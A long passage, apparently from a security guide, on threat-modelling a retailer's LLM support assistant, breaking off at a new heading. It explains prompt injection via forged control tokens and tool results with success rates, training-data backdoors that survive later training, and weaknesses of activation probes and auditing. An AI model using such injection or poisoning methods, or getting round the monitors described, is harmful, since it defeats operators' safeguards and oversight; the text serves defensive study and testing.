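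The timing of a response can reveal the user's prompt even when padding hides the response's size. To generate text faster, some systems guess several tokens ahead and have the main model check them, so correct guesses arrive in bursts. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes an experiment that used these patterns to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent, with more than 75% accuracy. With more random output, accuracy fell to 24% for one of the four guessing methods tested but stayed above 99% for another.

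An agent reveals more than a chatbot because it calls the model repeatedly. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted traffic from models they ran themselves. Their classifiers could tell which of ten models was answering with 97.7% accuracy, and which of six kinds of request a user had made with 76.7% accuracy. For groups of cooperating agents, the classifiers identified which of ten kinds of task the group was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. When they ignored message sizes and used the timing of the calls, they still identified the task with 54% to 59% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing.

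These figures are for an eavesdropper who already has labelled recordings of every possible answer. An observer of a commercial service would also encounter models and tasks missing from the recordings, so accuracy would probably be lower.

The support assistant's traffic follows a similar pattern. The kettle email took three calls to the model, for the order lookup, the refund and the reply, while a question about opening hours might take one. An eavesdropper could therefore guess that the retailer had just paid a refund, but not to whom. The retailer can hide the token lengths by requesting each reply in one piece instead of streaming it, which makes little difference to a customer who is waiting for an email anyway. The total length and the number of calls would remain visible.

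### Fine-tuning

Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on examples they upload. This changes the model's weights, so it can affect behaviour unrelated to the examples. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which a small number of hostile examples removed a hosted model's safeguards, and even harmless examples weakened them. In another study, disguised harmful examples passed the supplier's screening.

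The retailer might fine-tune its model on old support emails to make replies sound more like its staff. It would then have to measure again how often injections succeed, but its limits on refunds and order lookups would still hold.

Old emails also contain customers' names and addresses. Models can repeat parts of their training data, and Zhou and colleagues consider fine-tuning data especially exposed because the datasets are small and often contain duplicates. One customer's address could therefore appear in a reply to another without any order lookup for the software to block. The retailer should remove personal details before uploading the emails, or put a few approved replies in the system prompt instead.

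### Service integrity

A company that rents a model cannot normally see which model answers. Zhou and colleagues define service integrity as receiving the model in the contract and paying the correct bill. Let *M*\* be the contracted model and *S* whatever actually answers. For every request *x*,

difference(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

bill(*x*) = published price of the tokens actually used for *x*

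The definition uses the difference between the probabilities of complete replies because an honest model can give two different answers to the same email. The allowance *ε* covers small numerical variations between computers. The definition also requires that the files loaded with a model run no undeclared code, which matters most to whoever hosts the model.

A supplier could break the first condition by substituting a cheaper model, or by storing the weights with so few digits that the replies change noticeably. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit of nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Of the 31 services tested, 11 produced output that differed from that of Meta's published weights. This doesn't show that any of the companies meant to deceive, since a setup mistake could have the same effect.

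Swapping one model for another is a security problem as well as a commercial one, because the rate at which prompt injections succeed against one model does not carry over to another. A gateway adds another company that could make the swap.

Billing is harder to check. Many models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and suppliers charge for it. The hidden tokens can outnumber the visible ones by more than ten to one, so a customer who receives a 200-token reply may pay for over 2,000 tokens that nobody outside the supplier can count. Even an unusually large bill may be correct, because an attacker can make a model reason for longer. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack in which decoy puzzles in retrieved text slowed reasoning models by up to 46 times without changing their answers. A hostile forum post could do the same to the support assistant, which is another reason to limit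 the length of each response.

Several technologies could protect a customer from the supplier. Some use cryptography to run the model on data the supplier cannot read. Another, zkLLM, produces a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed model. Confidential-computing chips keep the data in a protected area and can prove to the customer which software is running there. Zhou and colleagues examined ten such cryptographic and hardware mechanisms and found that a customer could not adopt any of them without the supplier's cooperation.

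Speed is also a serious obstacle for the cryptographic methods. One of the few demonstrated on a model with 7 billion parameters took about five minutes per token, so a 200-token reply would take almost 17 hours. The chips are much more practical, adding less than 7% overhead to most requests, but the supplier still has to turn the protection on and let customers verify it.

Customers can run two checks on their own, though both are more limited. If the model's weights are published, they can statistically compare the service's replies with replies from those weights. One such test needed only about ten replies per prompt and had a median detection rate of 77.4%. For a closed model, only the supplier has a reference copy, but the retailer could send the same 50 invented emails every week and check whether the replies change. This would not show whether the original model was the right one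 or whether the bill was correct.

The retailer can also send less data. Its software could replace a customer's name and address with placeholders before calling the model, then restore them in the reply. The supplier would still learn that a customer's kettle arrived broken, and the software may miss identifying details in a free-text complaint.

### Assessing a new interface: vector prompts

Suppliers may add more channels. *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that would accept numbers in place of words. A model ordinarily converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. With a vector prompt, the customer would supply some of those vectors directly and could adjust them in smaller steps than rewording allows.

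Yang and colleagues at Salesforce tested the idea on Llama 3 8B with a task that rates the sentiment of short texts. As they added training examples, text prompts soon stopped improving, while 32 learned vectors kept improving. However, they found the vectors using the model's internal calculations, which a hosted service does not reveal. They regard their result as an upper limit because methods that only send queries generally do worse.

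The retailer can start assessing this interface by identifying who would write to it. If only its own developers supplied the vectors, they would be about as trustworthy as the system prompt. If the retailer bought vectors from a marketing company, that company would become a new source of input to every conversation.

Next, it can ask what its existing checks would catch. A developer can spot an instruction to refund everyone in a system prompt, but neither a person nor a text classifier can find such an instruction in a list of decimals. The retailer could test the vectors only by observing the model's output, and its tests might miss behaviour triggered by one kind of email. Yang and colleagues also found that the model drew on the vectors more heavily than on a text prompt throughout its processing. They did not test what happens when a vector conflicts with a written rule, so a supplier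 would need to test this before offering the feature.

Yang and colleagues argue that an interface that accepts vectors need not make a model easier to steal under a standard black-box threat model. But it would normally reveal the model's hidden width, which Carlini and colleagues had to extract, because users need to know how many numbers each vector should contain. The provider could avoid this by accepting vectors of another length and converting them.

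More seriously, vector prompts might enable some older attacks that recover a network's weights by changing its input very slightly and measuring how the output changes. Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why these attacks fail against language models, including that the models accept only whole tokens. Vector prompts would remove that obstacle, but others, such as the models' size and complexity, would remain, so the attacks might still be impossible. A supplier should at least avoid returning output scores to customers who can send vectors.

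The retailer could accept the feature if its own developers made the vectors, kept a record of each version and repeated their security tests after every change.

### Which channels matter to the retailer

| Channel | Who observes it | What leaks | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | Anyone who receives them | The hidden width, the final layer and possibly the prompt | The supplier; the retailer can keep scores from its customers |
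| Prompt cache | Others who share the cache | Whether somebody recently sent the same text | The supplier or gateway; the retailer can separate its own customers |
| Encrypted traffic | Network operators along the route | The likely topic, model or task | The supplier, by padding; the retailer, partly, by not streaming |
| Fine-tuning | Users of the tuned model | Personal details in the training examples | The retailer, by removing them first |
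| The service itself | The supplier and any gateway | Everything in the context | Only the supplier can close it fully; the retailer can send less |
| Vector prompts, if offered | Whoever can submit vectors | The hidden width and possibly more about the weights | The supplier |

The row for the service itself matters most to the support assistant, because the supplier receives every email and order record that the model reads. The retailer should replace names and addresses with placeholders, and its contract should state how long the supplier may keep the rest. The retailer should also connect to the supplier directly or use its own account keys through a gateway. Either option addresses the part of the cache row that involves other companies.

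The traffic row matters less here, since an eavesdropper gains little by learning that a kitchen shop has paid a refund. It would matter much more to a clinic or a law firm. Fine-tuning matters only if the retailer decides to do it. The rows for output scores and vector prompts mainly concern the supplier's secrets, as long as the retailer never exposes either interface to its customers.

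## Deciding when to look inside the model

The retailer had to learn a little about the inside of a model to understand why output scores reveal its hidden width, or why a shared cache makes some responses faster. It could study training data, attention and number formats for years, but each topic it added would make the threat model longer, and engineers with a deadline are less likely to finish a long one.

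One way to decide what to include is to ask what the engineers would do differently. A detail belongs in the threat model if it would change which interface they protect, which control they choose or how much remaining risk they accept. Let choice(*d*) stand for those three decisions when the detail has the value *d*. The detail belongs if it has two plausible values for which

choice(*d*₁) ≠ choice(*d*₂)

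The model's hidden width fails this test, because the retailer would build the same refund check whether the width was 2,048 or 4,096. The supplier's policy on training future models with customers' emails passes, because the retailer might remove more personal details or choose another supplier if the policy allowed it. A detail can pass even if the retailer can't find out its value. The retailer should then plan for the worse value or record that it accepts the risk.

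### Eight prompts or 81 risks

Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, offers a short checklist for people who call an LLM, whether they rent it or run it themselves. The name stands for eight prompts:

| Prompt | Example in the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A forum post asks for a refund |
| Hallucination | A reply gives the wrong return deadline |
| Anthropomorphization | Developers expect the model to feel bound by a rule in the system prompt |
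| Non-explainability | A customer asks why she got no refund, and nobody can tell her |
| Training issues | A phrase planted in the training data changes the model's behaviour |
| Over-reliance | Software pays a refund because the model asked for it |
| Missing security engineering | The refund service accepts requests without a password |
| Biases | The model believes complaints in fluent English more readily |

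The problem in the last row does not appear among the nine paths through the assistant. It can occur without an attacker, and every refund the assistant pays would still be within the limits.

Engineers apply these prompts to the model and the software that calls it, and continue to use STRIDE for the whole system. Shostack leaves out threats that concern only people who train models, but he keeps poor or poisoned training data because a caller can consider it when choosing a model. He also leaves out all mitigations, since other guides cover them and they change faster than the threats. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, he claims that a team can apply the checklist in under an hour, and that teams struggle with too much information about AI threats. He gives no figures for how many threats teams find or miss using the checklist.

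Shostack also rated his checklist against ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques from the non-profit MITRE; the OWASP Top 10, a list of common vulnerabilities; SAIF, Google's security framework for AI; and a catalogue from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group.

| Catalogue | Intended users | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Uniqueness of threats | Detail |
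|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | LLM users | Low | Low | High | Low |
| ATLAS | LLM users | High | High | Medium | High |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLMs | Developers | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| SAIF | LLM engineers | Medium | Low | High | High |
| BIML's analysis | LLM trainers | High | High | High | High |

These are one author's ratings of his own tool and its competitors, and he explains only a few of them. For example, he marks OWASP down for uniqueness because two of its entries fall under STRIDE's information disclosure category. Even by his ratings, SAIF takes as little effort to use as PHANTOM-B and gives more detail, so a team with more time to learn might prefer it.

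BIML's January 2024 analysis takes the opposite approach. It extends the group's earlier list of 78 machine learning risks and identifies 81 in LLMs, ten of which BIML considers most important. It places 23 of the 81 inside the black box, where the supplier decides what data to collect, how to clean it and how to train the model. BIML co-founder McGraw argues that even engineers securing an application that only uses an LLM must study that model's design.

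In an interview with Farrow, McGraw gives two examples of what a customer cannot see. One is recursive pollution, in which errors from current models reach the internet and become training data for later ones. The other is data debt, which builds up because training sets are too large for anyone to check. BIML pairs each of the 23 risks with a suggested rule for regulators. McGraw compares the result to the ingredients label on a can of food, although he concedes that a list of ingredients would not explain how the finished model works.

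Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) quotes BIML's view that controlling the use of LLMs without controlling their design is "folly". The Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* reports that BIML wants regulators to start with the companies that build foundation models before turning to downstream uses. Dark Reading also quotes Daryan Dehghanpisheh of the security company Protect AI, who thinks most attackers have easier options than attacking a model, such as impersonating someone to deceive a company's engineers.

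Shostack and BIML agree that a caller cannot change the training data. BIML concludes that someone with legal authority should open the black box, while Shostack concludes that callers should spend their time on what they control. They disagree about whether a caller can secure an application without studying the model, and the answer may depend on which detail of the model is at issue.

### When a filter and a model read different text

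A retailer that filters incoming email may not realize that the filter and the main model can process the same message differently. A classifier often has its own tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens. A small change in spelling can break a word the classifier relies on into unfamiliar pieces, while the main model still interprets the sentence correctly. An attacker who knows the classifier's model family can predict whether this is likely to work, because the tokenizer usually comes with the architecture.

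Disguised text can also give itself away. Byte-pair encoding stores common words as long tokens, so ordinary English needs few tokens, while text in a cipher breaks into many short ones. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes flagging a message when

characters in the message / tokens in the message

falls too low. Anyone with a tokenizer can calculate this ratio without access to the main model. A list of product codes or an email in a less common language would probably score low too and cause a false alarm.

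Control tokens are reserved numbers, and developers of open-weight models publish the strings that stand for them. If an attacker types one of these strings in an email, the tokenizer may convert it into the reserved number, and the model then receives a turn boundary identical to a real one.

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested the tokenizers of 256 widely downloaded chat models and found that all allowed this. The usual remedy is a setting that stops the tokenizer from recognising special tokens in messages, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained vulnerable with it switched on. Many developers had not marked the control tokens for tool calls and reasoning as special, so the setting did not affect them. The problem affected 85% of the 59 Qwen tokenizers but none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

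Their own fix uses separate routes for trusted and untrusted text. The software writes the real control tokens as numbers. It sends message text through a copy of the tokenizer from which they have deleted the table that links strings to control tokens. If *C* is the set of control tokens, then for every message *t*

tokens(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅

This is a guarantee about the model's input that does not depend on the model's behaviour. Its effect on attacks was mixed when they tried it on five open models with a system prompt that only described the task:

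| How the injected instruction was introduced | Success with the standard tokenizer | Success with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled copy of a marker | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

Text that only looked like a boundary worked nearly as well as a real one, and forged system messages worked better after the fix. The results changed when the system prompt also told the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, that instruction reduced the success rate of plain injections to 4.1%, but forged user turns still succeeded 98.3% of the time. The fix cut the success rate of forged user turns to 50.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Ministral-3-8B. The fix is therefore most useful to an operator whose prompt already stops simpler attacks.

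The retailer cannot install it, because customers of a hosted model send text labelled by role and have no control over how the supplier joins the messages and tokenizes them (*AdversariaLLM*, 2025). The retailer can ask the supplier whether message text can become a control token, and can delete any markers it knows about. Yang and colleagues found that deleting them makes a model much worse at answering questions about the markers, which matters for a programming assistant but hardly for this retailer.

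### Poisoned training data

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants examples in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves when a trigger appears, such as an unusual phrase, but otherwise works normally. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters each. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The researchers measured the attack's success by how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output. A rise of 50 meant the output was noticeably garbled. With 250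 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed.

For the largest model, those 250 documents made up a tiny share of the training data:

250 × 1,680 tokens / 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.00016%

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

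The figure of 250 documents in Shostack's checklist applies to a simple attack that makes a model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents, or whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

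*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addresses both gaps. The researchers poisoned the training data of three models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then put each through clean versions of the usual later stages: training on example answers, then on comparisons between answers, then on tasks that software could mark automatically. This produced agents that run commands on a computer, and the backdoors survived all three stages. These models are small, so the result doesn't establish how well a backdoor would survive in a leading commercial model.

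Only the developer can inspect or clean the training data. The retailer's deterministic checks already allow for a model that might produce any output, so the possibility of a backdoor doesn't change them, but it does affect checks that use a model. If a second model from the same supplier reviewed the first one's drafts, both might respond to the same trigger. A model from another supplier would be less likely to share the flaw.

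Poisoning is also a risk if the retailer fine-tunes a model on old support emails, because customers wrote half of that data. The attackers in the fine-tuning experiments supplied both the requests and the answers, whereas a fraudster who emails the retailer supplies only the request, unless he has also manipulated the assistant's reply. The retailer should therefore train only on replies that staff wrote or corrected, and limit how many examples come from any one customer.

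### Separating instructions from data inside the network

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by role, but they can also build the distinction between instructions and data into the network. *ASIDE* (2025) does this by rotating each data token's embedding by 90 degrees as it enters the network, while instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings.

If the word "refund" had the embedding (0.8, 0.6) in the system prompt, it would be rotated 90 degrees to (−0.6, 0.8) in a customer's email. The two embeddings have a cosine similarity of zero, so an instruction and a quotation of it already differ when they enter the network's first layer. An attacker cannot undo the rotation by imitating a marker, because the application decides which text to rotate.

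The designers found that this lowered the success rate of both direct and indirect injections on versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, without making the models less useful. Yang and colleagues tested released models with this design and a related one. The trained separation protected so well against their attacks that adding the tokenizer fix made no difference, but it lowered accuracy on harmless tasks by 11.4 percentage points. The findings on usefulness may differ because the two groups used different tasks.

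ASIDE has so far handled only single exchanges, in which a developer can clearly label each piece of text as instruction or data. An agent's context is harder to label because a customer's email, for example, is both data and a request.

Only someone who can alter and train the network can use the method. The retailer could benefit by renting a model built with it, and might raise its limit on automatic refunds slightly if the measured attack rate fell. It would still need a limit, because a customer who lies about a cracked lid is supplying false data rather than an instruction.

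### Detectors that read activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies the hidden state *h* by a list of learned weights *w* and adds a constant:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

If a probe's score passes a threshold, the software can stop the agent before it acts. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model has already calculated the hidden state. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes as active monitors that can detect dangerous conversations earlier and more efficiently than a separate model that reads the text.

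Early results from using probes to detect prompt injection looked very good. *DriftNet* (2026) cites work in which probes predicted whether an agent had encountered an injection, with an AUROC above 0.90 on eight models. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random conversation with an injection a higher score than a random one without, so guessing would give 0.5. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) extends the method to agents that work over many turns, and uses the probe to decide when to intervene in the agent's reasoning.

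Because attacks are rare, most alarms from a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would still be false, as they are with an input classifier. If the scores of hostile and genuine emails followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged about ten of the retailer's genuine emails a day would catch one or two of the five hostile ones.

Probes may also learn to detect the changes in length or format that an injection can cause in an agent's conversation, rather than the injection itself. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) traces this shortcut to position, length and formatting in six agents, and trains probes that do not use it. An older method, TaskTracker, avoids part of the problem by comparing activations from just before and just after the model reads outside text, so the rest of the conversation stays the same.

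*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes performed much worse on datasets left out of their training, apparently because they had learned to tell the datasets apart. The paper also distinguishes several things a probe might detect. For example, a model can recognise an injection and ignore it, so an alarm may only mean that the text is present. The retailer would want to know about such an attempt but wouldn't need to delay the customer's refund.

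All these probes need access to the model while it runs, which the supplier has and the retailer does not. DriftNet works from a log of the agent's actions instead, so the retailer could use that kind of detector with a closed model. A supplier could also offer its probe's score through the API. The retailer would then have to decide whether to trust a score it could not reproduce, though it could reasonably use the score to choose which drafts staff read first.

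### What auditors can learn from queries

A customer who cannot look inside a model might rely on an independent auditor. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that the auditor needs more than the ability to send queries. They distinguish four levels of access:

- **Black-box:** sending inputs and reading outputs.
- **Grey-box:** seeing some internal information, such as token probabilities or a few activations.
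- **White-box:** full access to the weights, activations and gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, and permission to fine-tune the model.
- **Outside-the-box:** reading the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Their main argument concerns rare failures. Querying a model can prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of queries can rule out failures without further assumptions. A backdoor is an extreme case, because an auditor who sent 10,000 ordinary emails would almost certainly miss the attacker's trigger. White-box access lets the auditor use gradients to search for failures more efficiently, and fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that earlier training only suppressed.

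Querying a finished product also doesn't show which part of it produced a result. Anthropic controlled both Claude Opus 5 and the safeguards around it, so it could measure how often browser attacks succeeded with and without the safeguards. An auditor who could only query the product would have seen no successful attacks and might have credited the model. Asking the model to explain itself would not help much, since Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations often differ from the process that produced the answer.

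Casper and colleagues suggest that looking inside a model could also provide evidence that a failure is absent. For example, if no classifier could detect users' politics in a model's internal states, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander to those politics than a set of answers that show no pandering. But the recent problems with injection probes show how easily such a classifier can mislead. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

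Google argued the opposite while lobbying the European Union in 2021. It claimed that there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box testing, which works on any model, shows the behaviour users will encounter and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so it doesn't directly contradict Casper and colleagues.

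Developers also worry that auditors might leak a model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts could bind auditors to secrecy, as in financial auditing. The researchers admit that designing flexible and secure remote access remains an open problem. If an API returned too much internal information, an auditor might reconstruct the weights.

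The retailer needs different evidence for different claims. An auditor can verify the $50 refund limit by reading the retailer's own software, without querying the model. If the retailer claimed that the assistant treats fluent and less fluent customers equally, the auditor would have to study the model, and Casper and colleagues' objections would apply.

### The same assistant on rented and owned weights

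Suppose a competitor sells the same kettles and gives its assistant the same tools, but runs an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on its own computers. The test gives different answers for the two companies:

| Detail | Retailer that rents its model | Competitor that runs its own |
|---|---|---|
| Message text can become a control token | Ask the supplier and delete known markers | Change the tokenizer software |
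| The filter has a different tokenizer | Keep sending suspicious email to staff | Do the same, and test the filter against the model's own tokenizer |
| Someone may have poisoned the training data | Choose a reviewing model from another supplier | Do the same, and verify that the weights file came from the developer |
| The network separates instructions from data | Compare measured attack rates when choosing a model | Consider training the model this way, and measure the lost accuracy |
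| Activations may reveal an injection | Use the supplier's score if it offers one | Build a probe and test it on the shop's own email |

Both companies should protect the same interfaces, because their assistants can do the same damage. Both should first limit refunds, restrict order lookup and keep drafts in plain text. They differ mainly in the controls they can add.

Control tokens show this most clearly. Six of the eight control tokens in Qwen3.8-27B are not marked as special, so the usual setting leaves them open to forgery. The competitor's assistant reads checkout notes, and a hostile note could imitate a tool result in which the warehouse confirms that a kettle arrived broken. Yang and colleagues tested forged tool results against this model, using a system prompt that told it to treat user text as data. The forgeries succeeded 53.4% of the time with the standard tokenizer and 0.7%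 of the time with their fix. The fix is a software change that doesn't require retraining the model, so the competitor has a good reason to include tokenization in its threat model. The retailer would need to raise the issue with its supplier.

The competitor should also assume that its attackers are better informed. Anyone can download its model, use the gradients to search for attacks and test them in private. Casper and colleagues note that attacks developed on open models have also worked on closed ones, so renting a model gives the retailer only partial protection. The competitor may still have to accept a higher rate of successful injections, or spend more to reduce it.

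A company can have a model's weights without knowing what data the model was trained on. TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* reports McGraw's warning that companies often build "their own" model by training somebody else's a little further, which leaves the original risks in place. The competitor can read every weight in Qwen3.8-27B but has no list of the pages its developers trained it on. BIML's ingredients label would therefore be useful to both companies, although neither could easily find 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens.

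The retailer's answers would change if it gave the model a decision that software could not check. For example, it might let the model tell customers whether a kettle with a damaged cord is safe to use. A limit on refunds would not prevent a wrong answer, and a reply that causes a fire could pass every check on recipients and links. The retailer would then want to know how the supplier trained and tested the model on such questions, and might want an auditor with deeper access to confirm the supplier's account. It could also have its software send any email that mentions a damaged cord to staff, so that the model does not make the decision.

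## Testing whether the protected interfaces hold

The software that enforces the retailer's limits on refunds, order lookups and replies can have bugs. A developer might type 500 instead of 50, or forget to apply the ownership rule to one of the tools. The retailer can look for such bugs by replacing the model with a program designed to break the limits. A separate test with the real model measures how often attacks mislead it.

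### Replacing the model with a stub

Testers can replace the model with a stub, a simple program that returns whatever output they choose. The rest of the assistant runs unchanged, so they can check that it has only permitted effects without finding an attack that produces each hostile output.

The retailer would run a copy of the assistant with invented customers and orders, a payment service that records refunds instead of paying them, and a mail server that keeps every message. Each test binds the conversation to a customer with three orders, then has the stub make a request:

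| Tool | What the stub requests | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | $50 on one of the customer's orders | One payment |
| Refund | $50.01, $0 or −$30 on one of her orders | No payment |
| Refund | $30 on a stranger's order | No payment |
| Refund | $30 twice on the same order, at the same moment | One payment |
| Lookup | A stranger's order number | Nothing from that order enters the context |
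| Lookup | An order number with a fragment of SQL attached | No other record enters the context |
| Email | A reply with a stranger's address in an extra field | No message to the stranger |
| Email | A reply that contains a formatted image | No image in the message sent |

The list includes a permitted refund because a tool that never issued refunds would pass most of the other refund tests. Testers should check the results in the payment records and captured mail rather than rely on the assistant's reply, because faulty software might issue a refund and then report that it had refused.

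The refund rule depends on the amount, the owner of the order and whether the order has had a refund before. With five amounts (−$30, $0, $0.01, $50 and $50.01), there are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations, and exactly two of them should lead to a payment. A deterministic check gives the same answer every time, so one run of each combination is enough. Simultaneous requests are an exception because their result can depend on which request arrives a few milliseconds earlier, so testers should repeat them many times.

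The stub should also produce hostile drafts for the staff web page while testers record all network traffic leaving the system. Monitoring only the documented exits can miss leaks, as the ReLeak attack through Copilot's sandbox showed.

A rule can work as written and still be wrong. For this reason, *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule system for agents' tools, recommends three further kinds of test. Rule-coverage tests check that at least one test exercises each rule. Mutation tests break a rule on purpose, for example by deleting the ownership condition, to see whether any test fails. If none does, the tests have a gap. The third kind uses scenarios written by somebody who did not write the rules, because the original developer may have misunderstood the policy in both the rules and the tests.

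### Two published tests of deterministic checks

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested software that limits which files an agent can delete. In 1,350 trials, no file outside the permitted area was deleted, despite 83 attempts to delete one. Of these attempts, 34 used a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, and would have passed a check that only compared the text of file paths.

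Leong calls this a test of correctness, not an estimate of how the whole system would fare against adaptive attackers. In 31 of 42 trials, an intermediary with valid permission still caused deletions inside the permitted area. The equivalent for the retailer is an undeserved refund on the customer's own order. These figures need independent confirmation, because Leong has released no code and the paper's second version withdraws several claims from the first.

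*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) came closer to a stub test of a complete agent. It presents ELBA, a system that blocks any action that breaks a developer's policy. The researchers first ran 105 standard attacks against four models. Every model resisted every attack even with the policy switched off, so no attack reached the policy and the result could not show whether it worked.

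ELBA's next test used software altered so that an agent reading an injection received it as its only instruction. Over 735 attempts per model, up to 42% of the injections succeeded without the policy and none succeeded with it. The policy also blocked legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 351 tasks during these attacks with the policy, down from 523 without it. A stub would be a slightly harsher test because it can be written to make any request, whereas ELBA's models still determined how to carry out the attacker's instructions.

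### How AgentDojo scores an agent

The number of undeserved refunds the retailer will pay within the limits depends on how often attacks mislead the real model, which the stub test doesn't measure. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed a benchmark for measuring this, *AgentDojo*. It simulates an office, a chat service, a bank and a travel agency, each with working tools and invented data. It pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attacker's text goes where an outsider could realistically put it, such as in the bill.

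Two small programs score each run. The utility function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and the security function checks whether the attacker achieved his goal. Both can inspect the state of the simulated world, such as the list of bank transfers. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They report three rates:

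- **Benign utility:** the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of attacked runs in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.
- **Attack success rate:** the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves his goal.

An agent that refuses to do anything would look best if judged by attack success rate alone. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports a less extreme case from tests on a small model. PromptGuard, a detector that throws out any document it flags, stopped slightly more attacks than a method that trains the agent to resist them. But the agent protected by PromptGuard completed only 16% of its users' tasks under attack, compared with 58% for the trained agent.

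An attack may also fail only because the agent lacks the skill to carry it out. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user task. The same paper reports that AgentDojo has more than 900 combinations of user tasks and attacker goals, up from 629 in its first version.

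The retailer could write similar tests for its assistant. In one, a customer reports a cracked kettle lid, and a note on the order contains an instruction to refund a second, undamaged order. The utility function would check whether the assistant refunded the kettle and replied to the customer, and the security function would check whether it refunded the other order.

The retailer should decide what counts as a success before it runs the tests. Leong scored the same 14,294 trials in three ways. The success rate was 1.2% when only deletions aimed at the protected folder or something inside it counted, 12.9% when deletions of a folder containing the protected one also counted, and 20.2% when any deletion counted. For the support assistant, it makes sense to record both the harmful requests that the model makes, which measure the model, and those that the software carries out, which measure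 the whole system.

### What a clean result means

Suppose the retailer runs 300 attacks and all of them fail. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest rate compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

For *n* clean trials the limit is roughly 3/*n*. If five hostile emails arrive each day, as in the earlier example, the attacks could still succeed this often:

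| Trials without a success | Highest compatible rate | Successful attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | One every 20 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 200 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every five and a half years |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. The retailer might reach 300 trials by combining 15 attack texts with 20 customer emails. If each attack text works on every email or on none, the retailer has only 15 independent results. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. Real attacks probably fall between this case and full independence, so adding new attack texts is usually more informative than adding new customer emails.

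Even 30,000 trials cannot measure resistance to attacks that nobody tried. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that a benchmark's success rate is an average over the techniques it includes, so it cannot reveal a weakness to a technique it omits. The paper recommends reporting the range of techniques beside the rate. In its tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker had to use a technique that imitates the structure of a conversation. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently did not explore it fully.

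### Attackers who revise their attacks

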